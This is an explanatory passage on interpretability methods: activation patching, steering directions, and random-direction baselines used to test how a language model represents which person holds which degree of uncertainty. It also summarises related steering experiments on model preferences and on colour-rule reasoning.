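A crossed dataset lets researchers change one factor inside the model while keeping the text the same. Suppose the text says that Maria is certain about the bridge and Tom is undecided. If the prompt ends with "About the bridge, Maria is", the model should continue with "certain".

The donor is a text about a door, in which Tom is inclined to say it was green, and it ends with "About the door, Tom is". The researcher trains a small set of directions on other items, copies that part of the donor's last activation into the bridge prompt, and looks at the new answer:

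| Answer after the copy | What the copied part controls |
|---|---|
| "certain" | Nothing that matters for this answer |
| "undecided" | Whose state the model reads out |
| "inclined" | The degree of uncertainty itself |

This requires three degrees of uncertainty. With only "certain" and "undecided", Tom in the donor text would have to share a degree with one of the two people in the bridge text, so an answer could have two explanations.

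Even if the answer is "undecided", the copied part may encode "the second person" rather than "Tom". The researcher can check this by repeating the test with a donor that mentions Tom first. If the part encodes Tom's name, the answer will still be "undecided". If it encodes his position, it will now refer to Maria, and the answer will stay "certain".

The opposite test keeps the holder and swaps the degree. Here the researcher copies from the word "certain" in one text to the word "undecided" in another, where it describes Tom, and then asks about both people. Only the answer about Tom should change. If directions trained on Maria's sentences also work on Tom's, this is a causal version of cross-holder transfer. The score should allow for what random directions achieve:

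transfer = (effect on Tom − random effect) / (effect on Maria − random effect)

If directions trained on Maria change 100% of the answers about her and 90% of those about Tom, and random directions change 30%, the transfer is (90 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 0.86. That would be strong evidence of a shared representation of degree, and it wouldn't depend on which features are easy to decode with a probe.

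### Steer the uncertainty and see whose changes

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of copying activations from a donor. The holder matters here because the emotion study took its directions from stories about invented characters, yet they changed the assistant's own choices. Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction at the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each emotion's reading had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand, so general disruption can't explain the effect.

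A direction for Maria's uncertainty might affect the model in the same way. A researcher could add it only at the words about Maria, then measure how sure the model rates Maria and Tom as being, how much it hedges its own answer to an unrelated question, and how much that answer varies over repeated attempts. If only Maria's rating changes, the effect is specific to her. If Tom's changes too, the effect extends to other holders. If the model's hedging changes but its answers vary as much as before, the direction affects how unsure the model sounds but not how unsure it is.

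Adding the direction at every token would be a poor test, because it could make everyone seem unsure even if the model normally distinguishes between the holders. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided a similar problem in the preference experiment by steering half of the activities and using the other half as controls.

Comparison with random directions is essential, and one is not enough. In the study of nine contexts, Steele and colleagues tried to switch the model from reality to the painting by adding the difference between two averages. This changed 48% of the answers, while 20 random directions of the same strength changed between 16% and 58%, with an average of 40%. Depending on which random direction was chosen, a comparison with only one could have made the method look much better than random or worse. In the copying test, just two trained directions changed 97% of the answers, compared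 with 58% for one random direction.

If the search is flexible enough, training can find directions that produce the desired answer but aren't part of the model's normal processing. Using few directions, testing on new questions and deleting the directions from an unaltered run all reduce this risk.

Finally, changing the model's statements about Maria may not change its inferences about her. In another experiment from the same paper, a rule assigned blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions trained on the reported colour changed that report every time but never changed who got the object. Directions trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. In Falcon3-3B, however, the colour directions also changed the recipient about half the time.

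The bridge texts can include a rule such as "Whoever is unsure should read the plaque". After steering Maria's uncertainty, the researcher asks the model how sure she is and who should read the plaque. If the model now describes Maria as unsure but still answers that only Tom should read the plaque, the steering has changed its description of her without changing the information it reasons with.
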